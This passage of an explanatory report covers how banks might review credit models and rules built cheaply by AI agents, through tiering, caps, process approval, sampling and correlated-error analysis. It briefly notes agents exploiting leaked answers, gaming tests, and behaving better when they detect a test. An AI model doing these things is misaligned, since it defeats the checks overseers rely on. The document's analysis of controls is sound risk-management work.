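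## When building a model costs almost nothing

Reviewing a model takes time because validators have to produce evidence and an approver has to read it. When people write a bank's models, their speed limits how much the reviewers have to check, but a builder agent removes that limit without adding reviewers.

### Four costs of a model

A bank pays for more than the writing of a model, and an agent lowers some of the costs much further than others.

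| Cost | What it consists of | What an agent changes |
|---|---|---|
| Building | Developers' time to prepare data, fit the model and document it | **Most of it goes** |
| Reviewing | Validators' time to test the model and question its design | **Part of it goes.** Agents can run tests, but people still have to judge the design |
| Waiting for outcomes | Twelve months for a card default, and the losses on loans made in the meantime | **Nothing** |
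| Holding a person accountable | The time an owner needs to understand a system well enough to answer for it | **Little.** An agent can explain a system but cannot answer for it to an examiner |

Suppose the card lender has ten reviewers who each work 216 days a year. If together they complete 120 validations a year, each validation takes 18 days of reviewer time. *The Risk Management Association Survey of Model Risk Management* (2023) found a median of two model developers for every validator, so building a model might take about 36 days. If an agent cuts those 36 days to almost nothing, the labour per model falls by two-thirds, from 54 days to about 18, and nearly all of what remains is review.

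The lender could retrain its 20 developers as validators. That would give it 30 validators, who could complete 360 validations a year, three times as many as now but far short of 1,000. It would also lose the people who know how to build a model when the agent can't.

Accountability takes less time per system, but the work accumulates. If an owner spends one hour a year on each system, 1,000 systems take up more than half of one person's working year. Software teams that use agents still do this work. For example, Microsoft says its .NET team, which maintains a widely used programming platform, still has "full ownership for everything we ship", including code an agent wrote.

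### What two software projects cost

The best public evidence that building has become cheap comes from software. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude agents translated Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, into the programming language Rust. Up to 64 agents at a time converted 535,496 lines in 11 days for around $165,000. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

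GitHub did something similar with the software behind Copilot, its coding assistant. The new version has more than 800,000 lines and took about three and a half months. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that the AI usage cost about $120,000 and that the work took roughly three weeks of the lead engineer's time. That engineer, Toub, writes in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026) that a rewrite of this size "wasn't affordable before agents". *Making the migration affordable* (Downie, 2026) quotes his estimate that a whole team would have needed a year or two. Sumner and Toub both work for companies that sell coding agents, and their figures for human teams are guesses, but the gap is too large for either problem to matter much.

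Both projects cost between 15 and 21 cents per line of new code. At that price, 2,000 lines of code to prepare data and fit a scorecard would cost $300 to $420. Having an agent try hundreds of variants would cost more, but probably still far less than 36 days of a developer's salary.

A scorecard is harder to check than either of these programs. As Engineer's Codex points out, an old program serves as a specification for its replacement. Bun already had a test suite with more than a million checks, which also worked on the new version because the tests did not depend on the language Bun was written in. Within two days of the first full test run, failing test files fell from 972 to 23. GitHub also ran its existing tests against the new code throughout.

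When an agent moves an existing scorecard to a new system, the lender can score a million past applicants with both versions and investigate every difference. The lender can't test a new scorecard this way, because it has no earlier version whose scores count as correct.

Even a very good test suite misses some faults. Sumner lists 19 known faults that the translation introduced, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. Credit data has a similar problem when two databases use the same field name for different things.

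The low cost also depended on people not reading all the code. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, notes that no human read all 800,000 lines. GitHub's engineers did review the work, but it arrived in 128 batches (InfoQ, *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite*, 2026), an average of more than 6,000 lines each. At Bun, two other agents reviewed each change while Sumner monitored their output. Tests and agents did most of the checking that people would once have done by reading, but a bank can rely much less on tests.

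Review can still become the slow part. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, found that the number of changes proposed by Bun's automated account but not yet accepted or rejected rose from 1,277 on 9 July to 2,475 on 27 July, or about 67 a day. Lockwood is a critic of the project, and unaccepted proposals don't harm users. But by 27 July the team had still not released the new version, which had been in Bun's main code for more than ten weeks.

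### How many models do banks have?

Risk.net's 2026 study of 44 banks, summarised on its page *Model Risk*, found that some had between 25 and 74 models in their inventories, while one very large US bank had between 2,500 and 4,999. Deloitte (2025) surveyed banks in Europe, the Middle East and Africa and found averages of 58 models at small banks, 132 at medium-sized ones and 365 at large ones. In three weeks, the card lender's agent could build as many systems as the average small bank has models, and in less than five months it could match the average large bank.

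It is less clear whether inventories are growing. McKinsey's *Evolving model risk management in the age of AI*, based on a survey of the same region, reports that the number of validations rose by more than 10% in a year and that about 80% of banks expect more models to need validation. *MRM*, a white paper that Risk.net produced with Moody's, describes "rapid growth in model inventories". McKinsey and Moody's sell products or advice to banks that have too many models to manage. Deloitte sells similar services but found that the number of models had been stable since 2023, which is more believable because it goes against Deloitte's commercial interest.

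The figures may not conflict, because a bank can validate more often without owning more models, or own more models without listing them. RMA found that among banks with AI or machine-learning tools, the share that included them in the model inventory fell from 90% in 2022 to 66% in 2024. According to ProSight, an industry association, more banks now record AI in a separate inventory. A stable model count could therefore mean that banks are keeping new systems outside the model inventory.

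Model-risk staff say that staffing has not kept up. In ProSight's 2026 survey, banks of all sizes said they had fewer model-risk staff than they needed. Most departments would say they are short-staffed, but Risk.net's study also found model-risk teams taking on more AI work with flat resources, and *From gatekeeper to coach*, an article in the same series, mentions cuts.

### If agents do most of the review

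The card lender leaves 880 systems a year unreviewed, so after three years its backlog reaches 2,640, which would take the current team 22 years to review.

Agents can take over part of each validation. If people still do a share h of the work, the lender's capacity is

$$\text{validations per year} = \frac{120}{h}$$

The agents' speed does not appear in the formula, because reviewers can work on one validation while agents run tests for another. If agents do 90% of the work, h is 0.1 and capacity rises tenfold to 1,200. Faster or cheaper agents cannot raise it further unless they also reduce the share left to people. (Computer engineers know the same limit as Amdahl's law, which says that the part of a job you can't speed up determines how fast the whole job can get.)

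| Work left to people | Reviewer time per validation | Validations a year | Unreviewed out of 1,000 | Unreviewed out of 5,000 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 18 days | 120 | 880 | 4,880 |
| 50% | 9 days | 240 | 760 | 4,760 |
| 15% | 2.7 days | 800 | 200 | 4,200 |
| 10% | 1.8 days | 1,200 | 0 | 3,800 |
| 2.4% | 3.5 hours | 5,000 | 0 | 0 |

Handing over 90% of the work to agents can increase the lender's capacity at most tenfold, and the actual gain is smaller because someone has to check what the agents did. If checking takes another 5% of the original time, people still spend 15% of that time, and capacity falls to 800 systems a year. The lender is then short of reviewers again, even at 1,000 systems a year.

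Banks that automate validation report much smaller gains so far. McKinsey estimates that automation cuts validation time by 30% to 50%, which would raise the lender's capacity to between 171 and 240. But in *Agentic AI set to drive end-to-end automation of MRM workflows*, a sponsored Risk.net article, a McKinsey associate partner says many banks report turnarounds only 20% to 30% faster. Both figures are for ordinary automation, and McKinsey expects agents to do better. Given what Discover's validating crew could already do with models that are now outdated, automating 90% of the routine work seems plausible.

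According to the same article, Santander UK uses software to gather the information for a validation and draft a first report that sets out the data to examine and the tests to run. Dorothee Ancira, the bank's head of internal validation, says this gives validators more time to question assumptions. McKinsey proposes automating more of the process. Agents would plan the validation, assemble and run the tests, and write the report. A validator would approve the plan at the start and the report at the end.

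People still give those two approvals, but their reviews are easy to shorten until the approvals mean nothing. A reviewer with 18 days per model can go back to the raw data, but one with three and a half hours can mostly just read the agent's report, and would miss any fault that both the builder and the validating agent overlooked. Few lenders in Risk.net's study let a language model's verdict lead to approval without a person's involvement, even for tests of generative AI.

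### Reviewing the biggest models first

The lender can review less, rather than faster, by tiering its models, which means sorting them by materiality and giving the important ones more attention. Banks seem to have room for more tiering. In *Lower-risk models face excessive reviews, banks say*, they complain of spending scarce resources on models of limited importance. McKinsey reports that some banks now review lower-tier models only after a trigger, such as a change in performance, instead of on a fixed schedule.

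Faults in small systems can together affect many customers. Suppose each of the lender's 140,000 new accounts a year goes through exactly one of its 1,000 systems. A hundred large systems handle 500 accounts each, and the other 900 handle 100 each. The reviewers can validate all the large systems and have time left over, but the 900 small ones handle 90,000 accounts, or 64% of the total. If 5% of the small systems are faulty, 4,500 customers a year go through a faulty system, the same number that nine large systems handle.

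Tiering also gives teams a reason to split models up. A manager who wants to avoid a full review can ask the agent for 50 scorecards that cover 100 accounts each instead of one that covers 5,000. That would have been too much trouble with human developers, but with an agent it takes only one extra sentence in the prompt.

The lender can deal with both problems by limiting the total business that runs on unreviewed systems. For example, it could cap them at 10% of applicants in total and block new launches once they reach that limit. Splitting a scorecard into 50 would then gain nothing. The limit has to count applicants rather than accounts, because a decline rule opens no accounts however many people it turns away. The lender also has to recalculate the share these systems handle regularly as they grow.

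### Caps, charges, expiry and merging

A cap on the number of live systems is the simplest way to keep reviewers from being overloaded. If reviewers can complete 120 validations a year and every live system needs one a year, the lender can keep 120 systems live, and a team that wants to add one has to retire another. That forces people to decide which systems are worth having. But the cap doesn't limit complexity, because an agent can easily combine 50 decline rules into one system. The lender would have to count rules and weights as well, and people would argue about how to count them.

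Charging teams for review makes them pay for the reviewer time they use. If a reviewer costs $800 a day, an 18-day validation costs $14,400, and a team that expects a new scorecard to earn an extra $5,000 would not submit it. But the charge most discourages changes that help customers without raising profit. A correction to the faulty three-accounts rule, for example, should be free to submit. The charge also gives teams more reason to replace a scorecard with an equivalent rule. As in the Gujarat experiment, the money should go to a central budget so that no team pays its own validators.

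With automatic expiry, a system stops running on a set date unless its owner renews it. If the agent adds 1,000 systems a year and each lasts three months, about 250 are live at the end of the first year instead of 1,000. This clears out forgotten rules, but reviewers still face 1,000 new systems a year, and renewals add to their work. A lender can tell within three months whether a payment-reminder rule works, but a card scorecard that expires after six months is gone before the lender knows how many of its customers defaulted in their first year. If renewal takes one click, owners will renew everything, so the lender should ask for evidence that the system is still useful.

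The lender can also merge near-duplicate systems. An agent that gets similar requests from several teams will build similar systems, and software can find them by running every live system on the same past applicants. A thousand systems make 499,500 pairs, which a computer can easily compare. For each pair, the lender should look only at applicants whom at least one rule refuses and count how many both rules refuse. Agreement across all applicants can mislead, because two rules that each refuse 1% of applicants will agree on 98% of decisions even if they never refuse the same person. Rules that match on past applicants may still differ on a new kind of customer, so someone has to review the merged version.

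None of these measures is enough alone, but they work reasonably well together. Suppose charges and merging reduce the lender's 1,000 systems to 300. Reviewers fully validate 60 of them, and agents do 90% of the validation work on the other 240. That takes as much human time as 84 full validations, and leaves reviewers the time of another 36 for rechecking live systems. The plan depends on choosing the right 60 systems for full validation, and on the charge discouraging weak ideas more than useful corrections.

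### Is the problem overstated?

The card lender in the example uses its agent at full capacity, but a real lender might not. Agents discard most of what they try, and a bank has to review only the systems it wants to use. If the lender puts no more than 12% of the 1,000 systems into use, its reviewers can already keep up.

Software teams accept a much larger share than that. In ten months, Microsoft's engineers accepted 535 of the 878 changes that a coding agent proposed for the core of .NET, or 61%. At that rate the lender would deploy 610 systems a year, five times what its reviewers can validate. A bank might be more selective about credit decisions, but the agent would propose only systems that looked good in testing.

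Banks are also adopting agents slowly, as the stable inventories Deloitte reports and Alexander and Xiao's doubts about banks' claims suggest. Slow adoption gives banks time to prepare, but it is not a lasting protection. A bank needs only an afternoon to give an agent permission to deploy, but much longer to hire and train ten validators. Banks are also slow to build validation tools. Only 4% of the European banks in McKinsey's survey had built dedicated ones for generative AI.

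A better argument is that nobody should want 1,000 scorecards. Each would have data on only 140 accounts, with about three defaults a year, far too few to fit a dozen weights. With 140 accounts, an estimated default rate of 2% has a standard error of 1.2 percentage points, compared with 0.04 points for all 140,000. Most of the narrow scorecards would therefore fit noise. One good scorecard would make better decisions and more money, so the lender's own interest should keep the number of scorecards down.

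This argument does not apply to rules, because a manager can think of one without any data. Engineer's Codex argues that cheap agents make it worthwhile to work through long lists of small improvements that were never worth a week of an engineer's time, and a card business has many of these. One team wants to decline applicants who share a phone number, and another wants lower limits for people who have just moved house. Each idea may be sensible and now costs almost nothing to try. The shortage of reviewers is therefore likely to be worst for rules, which are also the systems least likely to count as models under US guidance.

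## Approving the building process instead of each model

A lender that is short of reviewers could approve the way its agent builds systems instead of approving each system. Process approval means a bank approves a builder and the limits it works within, and any system that stays within those limits can go live without its own review. Banks already do this on a small scale with trading and pricing models that recalibrate themselves.

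### When does a retrained scorecard become a new one?

Suppose the card lender's software refits Ahmadi Achachlouei's one-input scorecard every week as repayment records arrive, and each refit raises the weight of the top bin by 0.02. An applicant in that bin, who has drawn 90% of their limit, starts with a score of 536 and gains just under half a point with each refit. No lender would run an 18-day validation for a change that small. But in week 32 the score passes the cut-off of 550, and the lender starts approving everyone in the top bin. After a year the weight has risen from −0.4 to +0.64.

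Whether the lender notices depends on which version it uses for comparison. If it compares each scorecard with the previous week's, none of the 52 refits looks like a new model. If it compares each one with the last version a person reviewed, and allows no score to move by more than five points, the refits stop in week 11, about five months before any decision changes. A limit on the share of changed decisions would give no warning, because no decisions change for 31 weeks and then every decision in the bin changes at once.

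The drift could be correct, since customers change. The limit only ensures that a person looks at the evidence before the scorecard has moved far from the version the lender approved.

### How the EU sorts changes to credit models

The EU has detailed rules on changes to the models that banks use to calculate their capital requirements. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2014) sorts these changes into three classes, partly by how much they reduce risk-weighted assets.

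| Class | What the bank has to do | Fall in risk-weighted assets |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Get the supervisor's permission first | 1.5% of the bank's total for credit risk, or 15% for the loans that the model covers |
| Prior notice | Tell the supervisor at least two months ahead | 5% for the loans that the model covers |
| Later notice | Report the change afterwards, at least once a year | Anything smaller |

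The regulation also lists changes that belong in one of the upper two classes regardless of their effect on capital. A bank that is unsure how to classify a change must choose the stricter class, and it may not split one material change into several small ones.

The thresholds apply only when capital requirements fall. That makes sense for a supervisor worried about banks having too little capital, but a change that wrongly marked thousands of people as risky would not cross any threshold.

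Small changes can add up here too. A weekly refit that lowers a model's risk-weighted assets by 0.4% stays well below the 5% threshold for requiring permission, but after a year the total has fallen by 19%. A bank could argue that these were 52 separate changes rather than one change that it had split.

It could also have argued that refits were not changes at all. According to the regulation's preamble, supervisors give permission for methods, processes, controls, data collection and IT systems, so keeping a model aligned with its data under approved methods falls outside the rules. That comes close to process approval. But the European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts these standards, rejected this reading in March 2026. Its *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards on amending Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2026) treats a recalibration as a change even if only the data have changed.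 Banks would also have to group similar modifications and measure their combined effect, which should catch the 19% fall. The draft needs the Commission's endorsement before it becomes law.

In other respects the draft loosens the rules. Banks had submitted so many material changes that supervisors had too little time for their own investigations, and improvements to models were delayed. The EBA therefore wants to require permission for fewer changes. Adding an input or changing a weight would usually need only two months' notice, unless it significantly changed how borrowers rank or crossed a capital threshold. A bank that changed its weights every week would still have eight or nine versions waiting at any time. Switching from a simple regression to a neural network would always need permission, because the switch makes a model harder to interpret and challenge.

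The EBA justifies reviewing fewer model changes in advance partly by pointing to newer capital rules, which set floors under banks' risk estimates and capital requirements. These floors limit the damage a flawed model can do. Process approval relies on the same reasoning.

### Models that recalibrate themselves in Britain and Canada

In SS1/23, *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), Britain's PRA expects banks to test material changes, including those that build up over time in a model that adapts by itself. The bank compares the model's output before and after the change with actual outcomes. During the consultation, some respondents objected that rerunning performance tests automatically would take too much computing power and might be impractical for trading and pricing models. The PRA replied in *PS6/23* (2023) that small recalibrations could add up to a material change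 that nobody had tested.

In October 2025 the PRA discussed AI models with 21 firms. Its slides, *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), recommend tracking the cumulative effect of non-material changes, but do not specify how much cumulative change is too much. They also warn that checking a self-adjusting model every six months may not be enough, and suggest fallback models that the bank approves in advance and a kill switch for extreme cases.

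Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) tells banks to set their own criteria for when a self-learning model has materially changed. This instruction appears in Munipalle's letter *Guideline E-23*, which answers comments on the draft guideline. Some respondents had also asked what counts as a "new" model, and OSFI dropped the distinction in response. Under OSFI's *Guideline E-23* itself, a change to a model's algorithm, parameters or supporting components should prompt a review, whose depth depends on the model's risk.

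Some respondents suggested that automated development processes should have their own independent reviews. Munipalle agreed, which puts the Canadian approach closer than the British one to reviewing the building process. But OSFI still expects banks to approve each model change before implementing it, so a review of the process would be in addition to those approvals.

### Plans for medical AI and limits for trading algorithms

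The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does approve some changes before anyone has made them. The maker of a medical device that uses AI can submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can carry out the changes it describes without a new submission for each, as the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains. A plan has three parts:

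- a description of each planned change
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing it
- an assessment of its benefits and risks

According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), the changes should be specific, limited and verifiable, and must keep the device within its intended use. For example, a program that reads scans might learn to accept images from another brand of scanner. The protocol sets out what can trigger retraining, which parts of the model may change, and how the maker keeps test data separate. According to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, the maker must follow the plan exactly and make a new submission for any other change.

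A card lender could write such a plan for refitting a scorecard's weights on newer accounts, but not for a request to "cut losses among new customers", because nobody can list the resulting rules in advance. The lender also has less to test with, because it must wait a year for defaults, while the maker can check an update immediately against scans with a known diagnosis.

EU rules for trading algorithms rely more on limiting the damage. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) requires a firm to test its algorithms away from live systems. The firm must also set limits in advance on the number of instruments and trading venues, the price, value and number of orders, and the positions the algorithms build up. Once a year it must validate the algorithms and test its systems at twice the highest volume of the past six months. It also needs a kill function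 that can immediately cancel every unexecuted order, so it has to know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is behind each order.

Even with all these controls, a person designated by senior management must authorise each deployment or substantial update of an algorithm that executes orders. The rules are therefore a good precedent for limits and kill functions, but not for skipping approval of each deployment. The kill function also can't reverse a completed trade, just as a lender that switches off a faulty formula still has the loans it made. The firm's duty to record who made each material change fits agents badly, because when an agent makes the change, the useful facts are the agent's version and the person who gave it the task.

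### A process approval for the card lender

The card lender could start with the credit limits it sets for new cardholders. It would use a scorecard that people have reviewed to decide who gets a card, and a standard formula to set the limit. The builder agent may write formulas that adjust the limit for particular customers, such as those who have just moved house, but it never decides whether to refuse anyone.

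| Term | What the approval allows or requires |
|---|---|
| Model types | Formulas that add up points from at most eight inputs, with the direction of each input fixed by a person. No neural networks and no prompts |
| Data | The lender's own accounts since January 2023 and one named credit bureau's files |
| Forbidden inputs | Race, sex, religion, postcode, mobile network, anything the lender learns after the application, and any input that no person has reviewed |
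| Credit lines | Within $500 of the standard formula, and always between $1,000 and $5,000 |
| Share of customers | At most 5% of new customers, counted across every formula built under the approval |
| Tests | Arithmetic, a replay on past customers, a hidden holdout and checks for proxy discrimination, all run by software that the agent cannot change |
| Staged release | A random tenth of the intended customers for four weeks, then the rest |
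| Rollback | Software restores the standard formula if average limits differ from the forecast by more than 10%, or if complaints or missed first payments exceed a preset level |
| Owner | The head of credit limits, by name, who can stop the process at any time |
| Expiry | Six months after approval |

At 140,000 new accounts a year, the 5% cap covers 7,000 customers. If all of them received limits $500 too high, the lender would have $3.5 million of extra credit at risk. If one in ten defaulted owing all of that extra credit, the lender would lose $350,000. The worst error in the other direction would leave all 7,000 customers with limits $500 too low.

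The four-week trial can show whether a formula sets the intended limits, but not whether customers will repay. The approval also expires before the lender knows the twelve-month default rate of anyone who received a card under it. The lender therefore has to choose limits it could afford if the formulas turned out to be bad. Rolling back a formula protects only later customers, because those who already got too much credit may have spent it.

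Some changes should void the approval immediately:

- a new version of the base model, or a vendor that will not disclose whether the version has changed
- a new tool or permission for the agent, or new standing instructions
- a new data source, or a new meaning for an existing field
- a new product or customer group
- a test that someone has removed or made easier
- a serious fault in any formula built under the approval

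Making a test stricter does not have to void the approval of the building process. Similarly, the EBA draft would have banks give notice before changes that clearly make their validation rules more lenient, but would let them give notice afterward for changes that make the rules stricter.

Software can detect most of these events by comparing the agent's configuration with the approved one. It may miss a change in what a data field means, such as when the credit bureau starts including rent in a customer's debts, so the people who manage the data have to report such changes.

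When an approval lapses, the agent stops launching new formulas, but the lender does not always have to withdraw those already running. A new base model does not affect them, but a change in what a field means affects every formula that uses it. In that case, the lender should go back to the standard formula until someone has checked the affected ones.

### Four premises, and how they can fail

The argument for process approval has four premises:

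1. The process is stable.
2. Its past output represents its future output.
3. The agent cannot game the tests.
4. The limits bound the harm that a faulty system can do.

If all four are true, a bank that has checked enough of an agent's past work can let the agent's next system go live without a review.

An agent can be stable even if it responds to the same request with two different formulas, as long as the frequency of faults stays the same. A factory's products also vary, but its managers can estimate the share of defective ones if the machines and materials don't change. The lender can keep the base model's version, the instructions, the tools and the data unchanged. But if the vendor replaces the model without notice, the lender has no stable process to approve.

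Managers may change their requests even if the agent stays the same. Once they learn that a limit formula goes live in days while a decline rule waits for months, they will rewrite some decline rules as limit formulas that give the lowest permitted limit to people they would rather refuse. The lender can define permitted requests narrowly and check recent work every month, which would reveal such a shift fairly soon. But these checks can't show how the formulas would perform in a future recession, so the lender also has to keep limits it can afford in a bad year.

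Agents in experiments have exploited leaked answers, and access controls can prevent much of that. Even without cheating, an agent that keeps submitting faulty formulas can get one through these tests by chance, just as it can with a validating agent. If each of 20 faulty variants has an independent 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one does, so the lender should limit the number of submissions per request. Its reviewers should also examine the design of each formula that passes.

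A dollar limit works well against financial losses but less well against discrimination. A formula that gives women lower limits because they are women is unacceptable even if it affects only 50 of them. Pooling the decisions of all the formulas built under the approval would make such a gap easier to find, but only after it had affected people. A person therefore has to review every input before the agent may use it.

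### What a sample of 299 systems can establish

To check the agent's past work, the lender needs a random sample of finished systems. They don't have to be live, so the agent can build them for realistic requests before anyone grants the approval. If a share p of all systems is faulty, the chance that n randomly chosen ones are all sound is (1 − p) to the power n. The lender wants this chance to be at most 5% when the fault rate is 1%:

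$$(1-0.01)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

If reviewers examine 299 systems and find no faults, the lender can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below 1%. Out of 1,000 systems, up to nine could still be faulty.

| Fault rate to rule out | Reviews needed, with no fault found | Time at 120 reviews a year |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 29 | 3 months |
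| 5% | 59 | 6 months |
| 2% | 149 | 15 months |
| 1% | 299 | 2½ years |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 25 years |

The number of reviews does not depend on how many systems the agent builds. Process approval therefore saves little if the agent builds 300 systems and a great deal if it builds 10,000. (For a finished batch of 1,000, a clean sample of 258 is enough to conclude that fewer than ten are faulty, but that says nothing about the next batch.)

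The calculation assumes that reviewers catch every fault in the systems they examine. If they catch 80%, a clean sample of 299 supports a fault rate below 1.25%, and if they catch half, below 2%. The lender can estimate the share they catch by planting known faults, then enlarge the sample to bring the limit back to 1%. That takes 373 systems if reviewers catch 80% of faults, or 598 if they catch half. A larger sample doesn't help with a kind of fault that reviewers never notice. If nobody checks whether "opened accounts" includes credit checks, even 3,000 clean reviews provide no evidence about that mistake.

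If help from agents let the team do 800 reviews a year, the 299 would take less than five months, but hurried reviewers would probably catch a smaller share of faults.

The lender also has to decide in advance what it will do if reviewers find a fault. With one fault in the sample, it needs 473 reviews instead of 299 to support the same 1% limit. If it corrects the agent's instructions, it can't just discard the faulty system and keep the other 298 results, because those results came from a different process.

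The choice of systems has to be random and out of the agent's control. It should also take account of size, since a 1% fault rate among systems could affect 20% of customers if the faulty ones were large. One solution is to review all the large systems and sample the small ones.

### What a base model update does to the evidence

Suppose the vendor replaces the base model the day after reviewers finish their 299th clean review. The results still apply to systems that the old version built, but they set no limit on the new version's fault rate, because nobody has reviewed anything it built. If the update had come after 250 reviews, the other 49 would support only the claim that the new version's fault rate is below 6%.

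If a lender reviews 120 systems a year and its vendor updates the model every six months, the lender has time for 60 reviews per version. Even if all 60 are clean, they can't rule out a fault rate just under 5%, or as many as 48 faulty systems in 1,000. The lender can't show that the rate is below 1% before its evidence goes out of date.

Test results from the old version of the agent's AI model may not hold for a new one. The new version will probably make fewer mistakes overall, but it can make one that the old version did not, such as treating a missing income as zero. Suppose an update raises the fault rate from 0.5% to 5%. The agent builds about 83 systems a month and reviewers sample ten, so the first month's sample has only a 40% chance of including a faulty system. Reviewers would need to check 59 systems to have a 95% chance of finding a faulty one, which would take about six months.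 By then the agent would have built around 490 systems, about 25 of them faulty.

The lender can keep some of the old evidence by giving the new version 100 requests whose results reviewers have already examined, then comparing the resulting systems with the old ones. The earlier review still applies to systems whose inputs and decisions match. If 20 of the 100 differ, reviewers need about two months to validate those 20. The lender should also run the old version twice on the same requests to see how many differences appear without an update. These tests cover only familiar requests, so the new approval should begin with a lower cap on customers.

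Another option is to keep using the old version of the model. That is easy with an open-weight model on the bank's own computers, but a vendor can withdraw a model it hosts. The bank would also miss improvements in newer versions, including a better ability to detect their own mistakes.

Regulators offer little relief. Respondents to the Canadian consultation asked to validate outside vendors' updates after deploying them. Munipalle refused a general grace period, but a bank may allow limited uses before validation is complete. The OCC's framework for examiners is more flexible. According to Morrison Foerster, it only suggests that banks may reassess a use of AI after a material change.

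### Which decisions can do without individual review?

Process approval is defensible for decisions that do little harm individually, that the bank can reverse, and that use inputs a person has reviewed. Payment reminders and small adjustments to credit limits fit this description. Weekly refits of a reviewed scorecard can also qualify, even though the scorecard decides who gets a card, because the design stays the same and the lender can stop the refits once a score has moved too far from the reviewed version. For all of these, the sample might need to rule out only a 5% fault rate, which takes 59 clean reviews instead of 299.

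A new scorecard or decline rule still needs its own review, even if the lender caps the number of people it can refuse, because wrong refusals are hard to detect or undo. If a sample can't rule out a 5% fault rate, up to 50 in 1,000 rules could be faulty. New inputs and new customer groups also need individual review, since the agent's past work provides no evidence about them. A prompt that approves or declines applicants needs it too, because a base model update can change its decisions the same day. In the EU, material changes to capital models need a supervisor's permission whatever the bank decides internally.

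Process approval therefore helps least with decline rules, where the shortage of reviewers is likely to be worst. In some cases the lender can avoid this problem by changing what a rule does. If the three-accounts rule referred applicants to staff instead of refusing them, a mistake would usually cause a short delay, and the staff's decisions would show how often the rule had picked out the wrong people. Each referral takes staff time, so this approach suits rules that affect a few hundred people a year better than rules that affect thousands.

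## Many models built on the same AI

Process approval can limit the share of an agent's systems that are faulty, but a bank also needs to know whether the faulty ones will fail together. Their mistakes partly cancel out if some overestimate risk and others underestimate it, but the losses add up if they all underestimate it.

In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve calls it sound practice to assess model risk in aggregate as well as model by model. Aggregate model risk arises when models interact or depend on each other, when they share assumptions, data or methods, or when anything else could harm several of them at once. A hundred scorecards written by one agent carry aggregate risk under this definition, even though the guidance does not cover the agent itself.

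A validator who reviews models one at a time can easily miss this risk. Suppose the card lender divides its 140,000 new accounts equally among 100 scorecards, each of which predicts a default rate of 2%. The agent made the same small mistake in all of them, and the true rate is 2.3%. Each scorecard then has an average of about 32 defaults instead of 28, but its back-test raises an alarm only if there are at least 37. About 22 of the 100 back-tests will raise an alarm, compared with five if nothing were wrong. Across all the scorecards, the lender has about 420 more defaults than it forecast. A single test on all 140,000 accounts would detect the problem, because chance alone would rarely move the total by more than about 100.

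### Why errors stop averaging out

Let M models each have an error with variance σ², and let every pair of errors have correlation ρ. The variance of their average error is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e)=\frac{M\sigma^2+M(M-1)\rho\sigma^2}{M^2}=\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{M}\right)$$

The second term shrinks as the bank adds models, but the first does not, so the variance cannot fall below ρσ². The table gives the standard deviation of the average error as a percentage of a single model's.

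| Models | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 32% | 44% | 61% | 80% |
| 100 | 10% | 33% | 55% | 78% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 32% | 55% | 77% |

If each of the lender's 100 forecasts has a standard deviation of half a percentage point around the true default rate, the standard deviation for the whole portfolio is 70 defaults when the forecast errors are independent (ρ = 0) and about 390 when ρ = 0.3. A lender that assumed independence when ρ was 0.3 would set aside far too little for a bad year.

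### A fleet of agents on one base model

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, apply similar reasoning to agents that act on their own. Both are Federal Reserve economists, but their August monograph is preliminary and gives only their own views. They start with one agent and adapt the formula banks use for expected credit losses:

$$\text{expected harm} = \text{probability of a harmful action} \times \text{severity} \times \text{reach}$$

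If each step has a chance h of going wrong, the probability that at least one of T steps goes wrong is 1 − (1 − h)^T. Severity is the size of the harm, reduced by the chance that the bank detects and repairs it in time. Reach is the number of accounts, records or dollars the action can affect.

In their simulation, an agent takes 12 steps with a 0.4% chance of a harmful action at each, so the probability of at least one harmful action is 4.7%. (By their formula, 24 steps give 9.2%, slightly less than double, although they write that the probability rises more than proportionally with the number of steps.) An attack raises the chance per step to 18% and the total to 91%. It also makes harm harder to repair and extends the agent's reach. Because all three factors get worse together, multiplying their averages gives an expected loss of $838 instead of the true $1,775. A corrupted table of past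 accounts could have a similar effect at the card lender. The agent would build more faulty rules, and monitoring that relied on the same table would be less likely to detect them.

Nagaraj and Lee keep most of the steps of MRM but change what each one involves.

| Step in MRM | Version for agents |
|---|---|
| Inventory | A register that ranks agents by autonomy, reach and how far people can reverse their actions, and records which base model, prompts and tools they share |
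| Conceptual soundness | A review of the permissions and limits around the agent |
| Validation | Independent testers who attack the agent, looking for cheap attacks as well as extreme ones, and who allow for agents that behave better when they detect a test |
| Monitoring | A comparison of actual harm with the assumptions, and a new validation when the base model changes |
| Capital | The cheapest mix of controls that keeps harm within set limits, since money held in reserve cannot recover leaked records |
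| Aggregate risk | No credit for spreading risk across agents that share a base model |

The last row follows from their second chapter. Each agent's harm there has two parts, its own independent mistakes and a shock that hits every agent on the same base model, such as a bad update. They measure risk by expected shortfall, the average harm in the worst few per cent of cases. As the number of agents grows, the expected shortfall of the average harm per agent approaches

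$$\frac{S\,p}{1-\tau}+\mu = \frac{1\times 0.03}{0.05}+0.15 = 0.75$$

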